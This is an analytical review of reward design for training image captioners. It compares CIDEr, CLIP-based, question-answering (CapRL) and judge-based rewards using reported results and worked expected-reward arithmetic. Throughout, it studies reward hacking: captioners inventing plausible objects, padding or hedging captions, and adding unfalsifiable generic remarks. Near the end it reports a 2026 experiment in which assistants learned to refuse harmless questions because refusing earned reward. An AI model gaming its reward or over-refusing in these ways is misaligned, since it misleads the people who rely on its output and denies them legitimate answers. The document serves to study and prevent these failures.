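CIDEr rose for all five captioners, and hallucination rose for three. Those three used attention, which lets a model concentrate on parts of the image, and they had hallucinated least before CIDEr training. With 5,000 test images, FC's one-point improvement is too small to mean much. Att2In's increase is also doubtful because it depended on how the captions were generated. The table uses beam search, which keeps several partial captions at each step, but when Att2In chose each word greedily after CIDEr training, its hallucination rate was only 10.8%. TopDown's increase of more than five points is much too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test images.

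The paper's hypothesis is that CIDEr does not penalise invented objects enough. In one example, two captions describe a woman talking on a mobile phone, but one adds that she is sitting on a bench, which does not exist. The false caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr and the true one 0.54. Across the captions of three models, the correlation between CIDEr and the absence of invented objects was between 0.19 and 0.26. The correlation for SPICE was only slightly higher, between 0.22 and 0.32.

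The objects that captioners invented were mostly plausible. A dining table was the most common, often after words like "sitting" or "on top of". The captioners that hallucinated most tended to make the mistakes that a language model would make without seeing the picture. A reward averaged over many images would be expected to encourage such mistakes, because a guess that is right for most photographs of people sitting down can raise the average reward even though it is wrong for some of them.

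### Captions that fit too many pictures

Rewarding agreement with reference sentences also favours generic captions. MSCOCO has about five references per image, and CIDEr averages a caption's similarity to each of them. A detail that only one annotator mentioned can match only one reference, and it lowers the similarity to the other four. The details that all five annotators mentioned are usually the obvious ones.

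Li and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a horse-drawn carriage. The caption "A horse drawn carriage on a street" scored 3.25 on CIDEr plus SPICE, while "Two horses pulling a carriage in front of a building" scored 1.15, although it is also correct and gives more detail.

The effect shows up in self-retrieval, a test of whether a caption fits its own image better than the other images in the test set. The captioner calculates how probable the caption is for each image, and the score is the percentage of captions for which the right image comes first. The score was 55.6% after supervised training and 38.9% after reinforcement learning. The drop probably overstates the damage, because the supervised version had been trained to make captions of other images less probable. Still, the captioner trained by reinforcement learning gave two photographs of dogs the same sentence, about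 a dog jumping to catch a frisbee in the air, although one of the dogs already had the frisbee in its mouth.

Luo, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminability Objective for Training Descriptive Captions*, trained a captioner to distinguish between images by combining CIDEr with a score from a retrieval model, which has to match each caption to the right image among several. A caption that fits several of the images gets little reward from the retrieval model. People found it easier to pick out the right image from the new captions, and several standard scores also improved, so captions did not have to be generic to score well on CIDEr. However, the retrieval model rewards a detail only if it separates the image from the others in the comparison, so a detail that every image shares earns nothing, even if a reader would want it.

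### Using human captions as a restraint

Li and colleagues tried to keep captions close to human writing by training on human captions and on CIDEr plus SPICE at the same time. Adding the two losses raised self-retrieval only to 42.6%, and the model still produced "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink and a". They also tried meta-learning, in which a model learns weights that adapt easily to several tasks. At each update, the algorithm takes a trial step towards each of the two goals, measures the loss after each trial, and uses both results to change the original weights. Self-retrieval rose to 56.9%, and CIDEr was slightly higher than with reinforcement learning alone (121.0 against 120.4). The evidence that this also fixed the unfinished endings consists of selected examples.

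Adversarial training replaces the fixed score with a second network, the discriminator, which is trained to distinguish human captions from generated ones. The captioner is rewarded when the discriminator classifies its captions as human. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* examined one adversarial captioner and found invented objects in 8.2% of its captions, compared with 10.7% for a supervised version. Its CIDEr score was also lower, at 79.3 compared with 100.4, though earlier human evaluations had found the captions comparable in quality. CIDEr can therefore fail to reflect improvements as well as declines.

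*A Thorough Review on Recent Deep Learning Methodologies for Image Captioning* (Elhagry and Kadaoui, 2021) describes a different adversarial system that raised CIDEr from 120.1 to 125.9 on the same captioning architecture and avoided mistakes such as duplicated words. The avoided mistakes are better evidence of improvement than the higher score, because other captioners had learned to raise CIDEr without writing better captions.

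*Learning Compact Reward for Image Captioning* (Li and Chen, 2020) addresses two problems with adversarial rewards. First, the discriminator usually gives one score to the whole sentence. In the paper's example, a caption with the wrong verb and a caption with the wrong object both receive 0.7, so the captioner cannot learn which word to change. Second, the discriminator can become much better at its task than the captioner, which then settles on a narrow range of sentences (mode collapse). Li and Chen's method learns a separate reward for each word. Basic GRPO also fails to show which word to change, because it assigns a single advantage to each caption.

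### Rewards from image embeddings

CLIPScore offered a way to do without references during reinforcement learning. With $v$ and $c$ for CLIP's vectors of the image and the caption, the formula is

$$\text{CLIPScore}(v, c) = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(v, c),\, 0).$$

A detail that no annotator mentioned can now raise the reward, as long as it brings the caption's vector closer to the image's.

Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, rewarded a captioner for the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the caption and the image. Its captions were more distinctive than those of a captioner trained on CIDEr, and they mentioned details such as the weather and the background. But they also became ungrammatical, with relevant words repeated or strung together at the end. CLIP learned to pick the text that matches an image from many candidates, which seldom depends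 on word order, so a string of relevant words can score as high as a grammatical sentence.

Cho and colleagues added a second reward for grammar. They damaged ordinary captions by repeating, removing or shuffling words, then trained CLIP's text encoder to recognise the damage, so no one had to label grammatical errors by hand. The added reward removed much of the degeneration while keeping the captions specific.

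Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) later built the correction into the reward model itself. In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, they fine-tuned a CLIP-like model to score correct captions higher than negative examples generated by a frozen captioner. These negatives were the kind of text a captioner produces, whereas Cho and colleagues had made theirs by damaging human sentences according to fixed rules. The approach is still limited because training may lead the captioner into a new kind of mistake that the negatives don't include.

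*MOCHa* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues, 2023) aimed to reduce hallucination and was an early example of combining several rewards. One component uses a language model trained to recognise contradictions and lowers the reward when the caption contradicts the reference. On its own, this would favour vague captions, which make few claims that could contradict the reference. A second component therefore measures how close the caption's meaning is to the reference, and a KL penalty keeps the captioner near its starting point. Unlike CHAIR, the contradiction check is not tied to a fixed list of objects, but it again depends on references and may miss a false detail about something the reference never mentions.

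### Which of these faults still matter

Broken endings are specific to word-overlap rewards. They arose because CIDEr rewarded length and barely penalized common words, whereas a language model that scores the writing is unlikely to reward "in a of a". The strings of disconnected words that Cho and colleagues saw are also less likely when the reward is based on whole sentences, but they can still occur if it ignores the quality of the writing.

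Captions contain invented details when the reward penalizes false details too lightly, and they are vague when it rewards true details too little. A modern judge can make either mistake, so neither problem depends on word overlap. Repetition can also survive in a different form, since a reward based on whether a reader can answer questions from the caption may not penalize extra length either.

Some of the resemblance to present-day models has nothing to do with the reward. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* found that invented objects appeared, on average, at the sixth word of sentences about nine words long. Hu and colleagues saw a similar decline in accuracy over the course of captions from modern models, before applying any reinforcement learning of their own. The 2018 comparison could separate the reward's effect from other causes because it tested each captioner before and after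 training on the reward.

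## Does rewarding captions for answering questions make them too long or less accurate?

Rewarding a caption for how well someone can answer questions from it avoids the worst faults of word overlap, because a fragment such as "in a of a" doesn't help them answer. In September 2025, Xing and colleagues used this kind of reward, under the name CapRL, to train the captioner CapRL-3B. Its captions are much more useful than those of its starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but about three times as long. The evidence on their accuracy is mixed.

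### How CapRL turns questions into a reward

The first three steps below take place before training and the other three during it.

1. The team collects photographs, charts and documents from the web and from open datasets.
2. A large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes five multiple-choice questions about each image, each with four options.
3. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answers every question several times, both with the image and without it. The team keeps the questions that this model usually gets right with the image and wrong without it.
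4. The captioner writes a group of captions for an image without seeing the questions.
5. A text-only language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reads one caption at a time and answers questions drawn at random from those for the image. The order of the options changes each time.
6. The reward for a caption is the share of correct answers.

For a caption $c$ and $N$ sampled questions $q_k$ with correct answers $a_k$, the reward is

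$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{reader}(c, \text{shuffle}(q_k)) = a_k\big].$$

The filter in step 3 removes questions such as "What colour is the stop sign?", which a reader can answer correctly whatever the caption says. About 75,000 images still had questions after filtering. When the team trained a captioner on rejected questions instead, it scored 1.1 points lower on average across five benchmarks.

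Shuffling matters because the reader tends to favour certain answer positions. With only one question drawn per caption, this bias made the reward noisy, and the trained captioner averaged 47.3 on the same five benchmarks. Drawing four raised the average to 48.4, and drawing eight brought no further gain.

Very few questions per image are enough, because the captioner can't predict which detail a question will be about and so has to include any that might come up. In a smaller experiment with 20,000 images, one question per image raised the average from 40.6 to 48.0, and three raised it to 48.5.

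### What the training improved

Xing and colleagues tested the captions with Prism, in which a language model answers benchmark questions from a caption alone. CapRL-3B averaged 48.3 over 11 benchmarks, up from 39.9 for the starting model and equal to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Two captioners trained with rewards from judge models averaged 38.4 and 42.5. The gains were largest on images full of text and numbers. On InfoVQA, a set of questions about infographics, the score rose from 40.2 to 64.8, while on the mathematical benchmark MathVision it rose by less than a point.

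However, the Prism test closely resembles the training reward, and the reader in this test was a fine-tuned version of the one used in training. Tang and colleagues ran their own Prism test on nine datasets and also found an improvement, from 45.8 to 51.1. But they measured gains of about 4 points on both ChartQA and InfoVQA, where the original paper reported 15 and nearly 25, respectively. The captions clearly became more useful, but how much depends heavily on the test setup.

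In a second test, Xing and colleagues used the captions to train new vision-language models, which they built by joining a language model to a vision encoder (the part that processes the image). They added a stage of training on image-caption pairs between a short initial alignment stage and the final training on instructions, and varied the captions used in the added stage. The table gives results for a model built on a 3B language model.

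| Captions in the added stage | Average over 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No added stage | 55.5 |
| ShareGPT4V, 1 million images | 56.7 |
| ShareGPT4V images, described by CapRL-3B | 58.7 |
| DenseFusion, 1 million images | 57.1 |
| DenseFusion images, described by CapRL-3B | 59.9 |
| CapRL-5M, 5 million images | 62.0 |

The most informative comparisons use the same images as ShareGPT4V and DenseFusion, two widely used caption datasets, because only the captions differ. The new captions added 2.0 points on ShareGPT4V's images and 2.8 on DenseFusion's, with larger gains again on images containing text. On DenseFusion's images, the InfoVQA score rose from 49.4 to 55.0, while the score on GQA, which contains questions about everyday photographs, fell from 62.5 to 62.3.

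This evidence is more independent of the reward than the Prism results, because the new models use the images themselves to answer the benchmark questions. But it does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the paper does not include the same test with captions from Qwen2.5-VL-3B before that training.

The training seems to have changed what the captioner writes more than what it can recognize in an image. Ye, Saveris and colleagues tested CapRL-3B on ten general vision benchmarks, where the model answers questions directly from the image. It averaged 72.3, compared with 72.6 for the starting model, and did noticeably worse on two benchmarks that involve reading text in images. The question filter probably explains why the training mainly affected what the captioner writes. It kept questions that the starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, could already answer from the image, so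 the reward mostly encouraged the captioner to mention things it could already recognize.

### Why adding a doubtful claim pays

The following calculation is an inference from the reward formula and does not appear in either CapRL paper. Suppose a captioner could add one more claim to a caption, for example that the object on the kitchen stove is a kettle. Let $p$ be the probability that the claim is true, $q$ the probability that a sampled question is about that object, and $s$ the reader's chance of answering correctly if the caption does not mention it. If the caption includes the claim and the reader trusts it, the chance of a correct answer is $p$. The expected change in the reward is

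$$\Delta R = q\,(p - s).$$

A reader who guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so $s = 0.25$ and adding the claim raises the expected score whenever the claim is more than 25% likely to be true. At $p = 0.4$ the object is probably not a kettle, but calling it one still raises the expected score on the question from 0.25 to 0.40. If no question is about the stove, $q = 0$ and the claim doesn't affect the score, even if it is false.

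The effect on correctness can be large. Caption B from the kitchen example makes twelve claims, nine of them true. If it made ten more claims, each 40% likely to be true, about four would be true and six false, and correctness would fall from 0.75 to about 0.59. The expected reward would rise if any question were about the new claims and would otherwise stay the same.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

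- The reader guesses evenly when the caption lacks the answer. CapRL's instructions to the reader actually include examples with a fifth option, "Can not answer based on the caption". A reader who follows them will choose that option and score nothing, which pushes the threshold below 25%. A reader who can guess well from the rest of the caption pushes it up.
- A false claim leads the reader to a wrong option. If the claim matches none of the options, the reader may still guess correctly, so being wrong costs even less.
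- Each claim affects only one question. In a very long caption, a new claim might contradict an earlier one or make the right detail harder for a small reader to find.
- Length has no cost of its own. CapRL's KL penalty discourages large changes from the starting model, including changes in length, but it does not target length specifically.

Hedging does not remove the incentive to guess. CapRL tells the model that answers the questions to use whatever the caption "explicitly or implicitly states", so "probably a kettle" may receive the same reward as "a kettle". The words "likely" and "possibly" are very common in the CapRL-3B captions that the papers print.

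The threshold is only the point at which adding a claim stops raising the reward. A captioner that can detect many more details than it usually mentions can raise its reward by adding claims that are almost certainly true. The calculation therefore predicts longer captions, but how much accuracy suffers depends on how reliable the added details are.

### Captions three times as long

Ye and colleagues compared the released CapRL-3B with its starting model. On the CapArena images, the average caption grew from 131 to 403 tokens. The CaptionQA score rose from 70.0 to 82.6, higher than the 78.7 they measured for GPT-4o, whose captions averaged 83 tokens. They attribute the longer captions to training only for question answering.

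A caption does not need 400 tokens to score well on CaptionQA. Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 83.9 with captions averaging 197 tokens, but it is a stronger model, so the comparison does not show that CapRL-3B could have done the same.

Some of the extra text is repetition. An example caption in the original CapRL paper uses 11 numbered headings to describe a photograph of a couple on a bench. Two consecutive headings cover the same British flag. The caption also calls the woman's dress emerald green under one heading and greenish-blue under another, and its "Text and Settings" section is about the sky. These flaws don't lower the reward if the reader can still find the answers.

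The developers recognised the problem. *CapRL++*, published in June 2026, extends the method to video and adds a reward for length:

$$R_{len} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{up to 2,048 tokens,} \\ 1 - \dfrac{\text{length} - 2048}{1024} & \text{from 2,048 to 3,072 tokens,} \\ 0 & \text{above 3,072 tokens.} \end{cases}$$

The total reward is the share of correct answers plus weighted terms for length and, for videos, correctly formatted timestamps. The paper calls the question-answering signal "hard-to-hack", but it also describes the length reward as a defence against reward hacking, because a captioner can pad its text to cover more possible answers.

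Without the length reward, captions kept growing during training until the token limit cut off more than 30% of them. Adding the reward stabilized their length and let the captioner produce its training captions about 9% faster, while results on several video benchmarks stayed about the same. The extra text had therefore added little that the reader could use.

However, the budget is far too large to affect captions like those of CapRL-3B. Captions of 150 and 1,500 tokens both receive the maximum length reward of 1. If every caption in a group is under 2,048 tokens, subtracting the group mean cancels the length reward. The rule stops captions from growing indefinitely, but it would not penalise an increase from 131 to 403 tokens. The paper's Prism and pretraining results for images are the same as in 2025, so they provide no new evidence about whether shorter image captions would work as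 well.

*CapRL++* also switches to generating questions with two strong models, Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 3 Flash, to reduce the influence of any single model's tendencies. A wider range of questions is more likely to catch a false claim. But it also rewards captions for covering more details, so the incentive to write longer captions remains.

### Whether accuracy fell

The strongest evidence that captions become less accurate during training comes from Tang and colleagues, who saw correctness drop late in training while the reward was still rising. They explain, consistent with the calculation above, that the captioner learns to answer the questions while inventing details that the questions don't cover. They don't give the size of the drop in the text, but they responded to it by adding a separate reward for correctness.

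Their tests of finished captioners show much smaller changes. On a claim-level hallucination test, where higher scores mean fewer hallucinations, CapRL-3B averaged 66.91 over nine datasets, compared with 67.77 for its starting model. Tang and colleagues call this a significant increase in hallucination, but the difference is less than one point and their table gives no margin of error. The score fell on seven datasets, by up to 3.2 points, and rose on two, including by 2.1 points on ChartQA.

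They also trained a different model, Qwen3-VL-2B, with only a question-answering reward. Its hallucination score improved by 1.3 points on ChartQA and fell by 0.4 on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. These results may look milder than the curves because, if correctness rises before dropping late in training, the finished model can end up close to where it started.

The developers' own test instead found a slight improvement. *CapRL++* reports a factuality score of 80.5 for the trained 3B captioner, compared with 79.3 for the starting model. The test method comes from *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, which Tang and colleagues also drew on, so two tests of the same type disagree on whether training made captions more or less factual.

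| Measure | Tested by | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | After CapRL training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | Ye and colleagues | 131 | 403 |
| CaptionQA | Ye and colleagues | 70.0 | 82.6 |
| DCScore | Ye and colleagues | 43.3 | 48.6 |
| Coverage | *CapRL++* | 59.3 | 73.7 |
| Factuality | *CapRL++* | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| Hallucination test (higher is better) | Tang and colleagues | 67.8 | 66.9 |

The higher DCScore doesn't show whether the captions became less accurate, because a large gain in coverage can raise the score even if precision falls. Tests of overall preference are also inconclusive, because CapRL-3B ranks above its starting model in one and below it in another.

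In both accuracy tests, the share of true claims hardly changed, even though the captions became about three times as long. If the number of claims grew in proportion to length, and the score from Tang and colleagues is roughly the percentage of true claims, the added claims were about 66% or 67% accurate, almost the same as the original ones. CapRL-3B was evidently not filling its captions with guesses close to the 25% threshold. This fits the question filter, which selected details the starting model could already detect.

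Even if the share of false claims stays the same, a longer caption contains more of them. By the more favourable factuality scores, if the starting model made 20 claims about an image, about 4 would be false. A caption three times as long would make about 60 claims, about 12 of them false. The true increase may be smaller if the caption repeats itself, but someone who reads all of it will probably come across more false statements than before.

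Two examples from Ye and colleagues show the kind of detail involved. One photograph shows a statue with a bird on its head and, according to the human reference, a stone hand reaching in from the left. CapRL-3B's caption describes a gloved hand, probably a gardener's, and adds that spots on the statue's arm may be ants. The other photograph shows a carved pumpkin, and the model's caption mentions a piece of paper with the number 4 on it, possibly from a shopping basket, which is not in the reference. The starting model's captions made fewer claims but also contained mistakes, such as describing the pumpkin's mouth as not visible.

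The video results of *CapRL++* show a larger loss of precision. The captioner started from Qwen3-VL-4B, and a language model compared its captions with references on two benchmarks, Dream-1K and the action and object parts of CaReBench.

| Video test | Recall before → after | Precision before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 → 45.4 | 89.4 → 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 → 40.6 | 81.5 → 70.5 |
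| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 → 54.8 | 80.3 → 70.6 |

The paper calls this an inherent trade-off of longer and denser captions. It attributes part of the drop to errors and part to true details that are hard to match because the references lack them. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how many claims are false. Still, the drop of 7 to 11 points occurred with the length reward in place, so limiting extreme length did not prevent it. The figures cannot be applied to still images, because a video captioner can also get events, their order and their timing wrong.

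### Readers for whom length matters less

Whether a caption of 403 tokens is too long depends on who reads it. At an ordinary speaking pace, it takes about two minutes to read aloud, which is a long time for a blind person who wants to know what is in a packet. A language model can process the same text almost instantly, and numbered headings may help a small model find the right detail.

The pretraining results are the best argument for CapRL. Models pretrained on its long, list-like captions did better than models pretrained on other captions of the same images. The benefit of the additional information outweighed any harm from the false claims on these benchmarks. For a dataset of infographics and documents, a complete transcription of the figures may be what the developers need, even if it is tedious to read.

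That argument supports detail more than repetition. The *CapRL++* experiment with the length reward suggests that some of the text can be cut without much loss to a machine reader, and every unnecessary token adds to the compute needed to write millions of captions and train on them. The pretraining tests also measure only the average effect on benchmark scores, so they do not show whether a model trained on these captions becomes more likely to invent a gardener's glove or a stray number when it describes a picture itself.

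## Why do judge, preference and accuracy rewards produce short or generic captions?

Adding a doubtful detail to a caption often raises a question-answering reward but usually lowers an accuracy reward. The easiest way for a captioner to avoid this penalty is to describe less. If the training setup discourages short captions, the captioner can instead add remarks that a judge is unlikely to mark as false. Judges that score whole captions and rewards learned from preferences can create the same incentives, even when their designers want detail.

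### Why accuracy rewards favour saying less

Suppose correctness is the only reward. A caption makes $n$ claims, of which $t$ are true, and the captioner could add one more claim that has probability $p$ of being true. The expected change in correctness is

$$\frac{t+p}{n+1}-\frac{t}{n}=\frac{p-t/n}{n+1}.$$

A new claim therefore raises the expected reward only if its probability of being true is higher than the fraction of the caption's existing claims that are true. Caption B from the kitchen example has nine true claims out of twelve, so a new claim must be more than 75% likely to be true. If the object on the stove is 70% likely to be a kettle, mentioning the kettle lowers expected correctness from 0.750 to 0.746. Under the question-answering reward, the same claim would raise the reader's chance of correctly answering a question about the stove from 25% to 70%.

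The same arithmetic applies in reverse to deletion. Dropping any claim that is less certain than the average raises expected correctness. It also raises the average, so claims that used to be above it may now fall below. Take a caption with five claims that are 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 40% likely to be true:

| Claims kept | Expected correctness |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.75 |
| The four surest | 0.84 |
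| The three surest | 0.88 |
| The two surest | 0.93 |
| The surest one | 0.95 |

The 80% claim raises the average while the 40% claim is in the caption, but lowers it once the 40% claim is removed. The best caption under this reward therefore contains a single claim. GRPO pushes the captioner in this direction because rollouts that leave out difficult details tend to have a smaller share of incorrect claims.

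A reward that counts errors penalizes additional claims even more. If the reward is minus the number of false claims, adding a claim that is true with probability $p$ changes it by $-(1-p)$ on average. This change is never positive, so an empty caption gets the highest possible score.

Giving credit for detail weakens the incentive. If a true claim earns $a$ and a false one costs $b$, adding a claim pays when

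$$p > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If an error lowers the reward as much as a true detail raises it, the threshold is 50%. If an error lowers it twice as much, the threshold is 67%. If the judge doesn't notice when details are missing, $a$ is close to zero and the threshold approaches 100%. A judge who scores the whole caption has to notice omissions and decide how much they matter, so the threshold depends on the judge's attention as well as on the instructions.

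Rewarding coverage does not always keep captions from getting shorter. Ye and colleagues rewarded both coverage and correctness, but captions still shrank from 131 tokens to about 80 when the length rule set no minimum.

### Training on one overall score

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports two training runs in which captions got shorter when the reward was a judge's overall score. Both runs started with Qwen3-VL-32B, fine-tuned on long captions written by Gemini 3 Pro, and trained it with GRPO on 10,000 images, with eight rollouts per image. Gemini 3 Pro also judged the captions, scoring each from 0 to 10. The judge saw the image in both runs, and in one it also saw a reference caption by Gemini.

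The judge was instructed to look for coverage of the important content as well as factual correctness, not to reward length or flowery style for its own sake, and to penalise hallucination more than omission.

In both runs the reward rose quickly while the captions became much shorter. The team had Gemini count false claims and missing facts on 160 images with human captions. False claims fell rapidly, while missing facts rose. The captions shrank most, and missed the most facts, when the judge had no reference.

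A separate benchmark, Capability, shows which kinds of detail got worse. It gives each kind an F1 score, which both errors and omissions can lower.

| Kind of detail | Before reinforcement learning | Judge with reference | Judge without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 44.1 | 37.0 | 31.1 |
| Character identity | 44.5 | 38.9 | 37.4 |
| Object category | 81.2 | 79.8 | 74.8 |
| Text in the image | 95.4 | 93.8 | 91.5 |
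| Colour | 71.0 | 70.7 | 67.8 |
| Spatial relations | 57.9 | 57.2 | 55.6 |
| Scene | 79.0 | 78.3 | 78.2 |
| Style | 88.6 | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| Camera angle | 63.8 | 66.3 | 67.3 |
| Average | 69.5 | 67.9 | 65.8 |

The largest losses were in counting objects and naming characters, which the captioner had already done worst. This is expected from the precision arithmetic, because dropping the least certain claims raises precision most. "Several chairs" is safer than "seven chairs", and a judge may not detect that the number is missing. Scores for scene, style and camera angle barely fell, because these describe the picture as a whole and fit easily into a short caption. Hallucinations were falling at the same time, so the lower scores are more likely due to omissions than to new errors.

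The captioner's average score on five tests where it answered questions directly about images rose from 58.2 to 61.3 in the run with a reference and to 60.1 in the run without one. It could still recognize at least as much in an image as before, but its captions included less of what it recognized.

A reference caption probably helps because it gives the judge a list of things to look for. The team tested this by having Gemini evaluate the same captions with and without the human references. Without them, Gemini found 0.44 missing facts per caption instead of 0.80, and 0.97 hallucinations instead of 1.52. In the formula above, both $a$ and $b$ shrink, $a$ slightly more, so the threshold would rise only a little. Part of the difference may also come from the prompts, because the one without a reference included an instruction to ignore minor background details.

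These runs do not prove that a single overall score will always shorten captions. The instruction to penalise hallucination more than omission by itself raises the threshold for including a detail, and the team did not train a captioner without it. But this instruction is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the project's own reward, which compares captions claim by claim, also penalises hallucinations more than omissions and did not cause the severe shortening.

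### Hedging as a way to avoid errors

A captioner can also keep a doubtful detail but word it so that it is hard to mark as false. Suppose a car is 60% likely to be red and 30% likely to be orange. "A red car" is then 60% likely to be true, and "a red or orange car" is 90% likely to be true. If the caption's other claims are 75% likely to be true on average, the first wording lowers its expected correctness and the second raises it. "Possibly red" is even safer, because it is hard to call false whatever the car's colour.

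*ClaimDiff-RL* treats hedging as reward hacking when the image is clear. Its claim-by-claim judge is instructed to mark such hedges as errors, and a program applies a second penalty. The program searches the caption for expressions such as "possibly", "appears" and "some kind of", allows one for every 90 words, and multiplies the reward by about 0.90 for each extra one.

The second penalty reduced the captioner's hedging from 1.75 expressions per 100 words to 0.89, or from about four hedges to two in a 250-word caption. The number of hallucinations per caption hardly changed (1.60 without the penalty and 1.52 with it), so the captioner did not hedge less at the expense of accuracy. The comparison doesn't show how much of the hedging came from reinforcement learning, because the paper gives no rate for the captioner before training.

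Some hedging is useful. A blind person who reads "possibly a kettle" knows to be careful, while "a kettle" may mislead them. The free allowance permits some hedges, but matching captions against a list of phrases can't separate honest uncertainty from evasion. Only the judge can do that, by checking whether the image shows enough to be certain.

### Remarks that no judge can refute

The captioner can raise its accuracy by removing doubtful claims, or by adding claims that are almost certain to be judged correct, even if they describe nothing specific to the image.

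Ye and colleagues included a rule against this in their training reward, which combines the same three qualities as b-CapScore. The rule is stricter than the one in b-CapScore because a person must be able to point to the thing itself, not just to evidence for it. "A red door" and "sign reads STOP" can pass, while "adds depth" and "inviting the viewer" fail even if the judge agrees with them. To test the rule, they trained a captioner from Qwen2.5-VL-3B without it.

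| Captioner | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Full reward | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Full reward without the pointing rule | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 240 |

Without the rule, the captions were nearly twice as long as before training, yet a reader could answer fewer questions from them. If there were no draws, their CapArena score of −85.7 would mean they won about 7% of comparisons, compared with 33% for the starting model. The paper gives one result per setting, and its CapArena scores for what appears to be the same full model differ by 7 points between two experiments. Small gaps are therefore unreliable, but the full model scored more than 70 points higher than the model trained without the rule.

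The photograph in the printed example shows three stone blocks against a red background. The caption written without the rule gives the number of stones, their rough shapes and the background colour, but most of the rest is about harmony, tranquillity and "the enduring beauty of nature". The version trained with the rule also mentions the white surface, the cracks and the worn edges. It still calls the composition "simple yet striking", so the rule reduces this kind of prose without removing it.

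A judge asked whether each claim is correct may accept a generic remark, such as "a sense of balance" for a photograph of stones, because nothing in the picture contradicts it. The remark would also suit thousands of other pictures, so a captioner can make it without looking closely at this one. In the precision formula, its probability of passing is close to 1, well above that of the average claim.

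If caption B gains ten remarks of this kind and the judge accepts them all, its measured correctness rises from 9 out of 12 (0.75) to 19 out of 22 (0.86). The three false claims remain, and the caption covers no more of the kitchen. Under the pointing rule, the ten remarks count as failures and correctness falls to 9 out of 22 (0.41). The rule has such a large effect because the judge's instructions require it to extract every claim, including subjective ones, so each remark either raises or lowers the score.

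The other parts of the reward probably increased the incentive to pad captions. Smooth sentences about atmosphere can earn a good linguistic grade, and captions less than half as long as the reference lose that grade entirely. A captioner that cannot raise its accuracy by stopping early can still add safe remarks.

Ye and colleagues also argue that preference tests such as CapArena favour fluent but generic captions. They cite a run without the correctness reward, which did about as well as the full model on CapArena although its DCScore fell below that of the starting model. The run without the pointing rule is evidence against a strong version of their claim, because GPT-4o almost always preferred the opponent's captions. A pairwise judge may overlook some loss of accuracy in a well-written caption but still reject one that mostly describes atmosphere.

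The pointing rule also undervalues reasonable inferences from world knowledge, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. In the training version, "happy" and "family" fail the test, although someone who cannot see a photograph may well want to know whether the people in it look happy. Such details can earn a reward only through coverage, if the reference caption mentions them.

### Learned preferences in vision-language assistants

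Developers of assistants that answer questions about images met related problems before these captioning experiments. These assistants are often trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is trained to score highly with that model. People's choices reflect style as well as accuracy. A reward model that perceives images poorly may learn to judge style more easily than accuracy, and the assistant can then score highly by confidently describing made-up details.

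Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, tried to prevent this when they trained the assistant LLaVA-RLHF. They gave the reward model additional facts about the image, such as human-written captions, so that it did not have to judge from the image alone. If an answer mentioned a dog that wasn't in the image, it would conflict with those facts. A false detail can still pass if the facts don't cover it. The same facts could in principle help a reward model detect omissions, much as the reference caption helped the judge in *ClaimDiff-RL*.

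*RLAIF-V* (2025) replaced the human choices with feedback from an openly available vision-language model. The method splits each answer into claims, has the model check whether each one is correct, and scores the answer by how many the model rejects. The assistant then learns to favour the answer with fewer rejected claims in each pair. Checking separate claims is easier than judging a whole answer, and the score no longer directly rewards a fluent style.

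But this score is the error count described earlier, so an additional claim can never improve it. An answer with four true claims ties with one that has twelve, and beats one that has eleven true claims and one false claim. The score therefore doesn't reward detail. Whether answers get shorter depends on other parts of the training, such as how the developers choose the pairs and how far the assistant can move from its starting point.

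*ClaimDiff-RL* makes the broader criticism that, with preferences between complete outputs, developers cannot tell from a higher score alone whether a caption has become better grounded in the image, less detailed or merely safer. Anyone who reports a lower hallucination rate after preference training should therefore also report caption length and missing facts.

A 2026 experiment with automated rewards shows that an assistant can learn to refuse too often when saying almost nothing lets it avoid errors. Yao and colleagues trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusal. A larger judge model classified 42.6% of the smallest model's outputs as reward hacking, and 48.1% when the training used ambiguous cases. In many of these outputs, the model refused questions it should have answered.

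Larger models reduced the problem but did not solve it. At 32 billion parameters, the size of the captioner in *ClaimDiff-RL*, the hacking rate was 18.3%, but 54.9% of the answers were still worse than the supervised model's. Adding a check against reference answers lowered the hacking rate to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest. Refusing a question is much more drastic than leaving a lamp out of a caption, but the incentive is similar, because a reward that penalizes wrong statements and barely penalizes missing ones favors saying less.

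### Does likelihood training explain generic captions?

*Escaping the Likelihood Trap* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) instead attributes generic captions to maximum-likelihood training, in which the model learns to imitate reference captions, and to the KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. It argues that both push a captioner towards common, high-probability templates and suppress fine detail.

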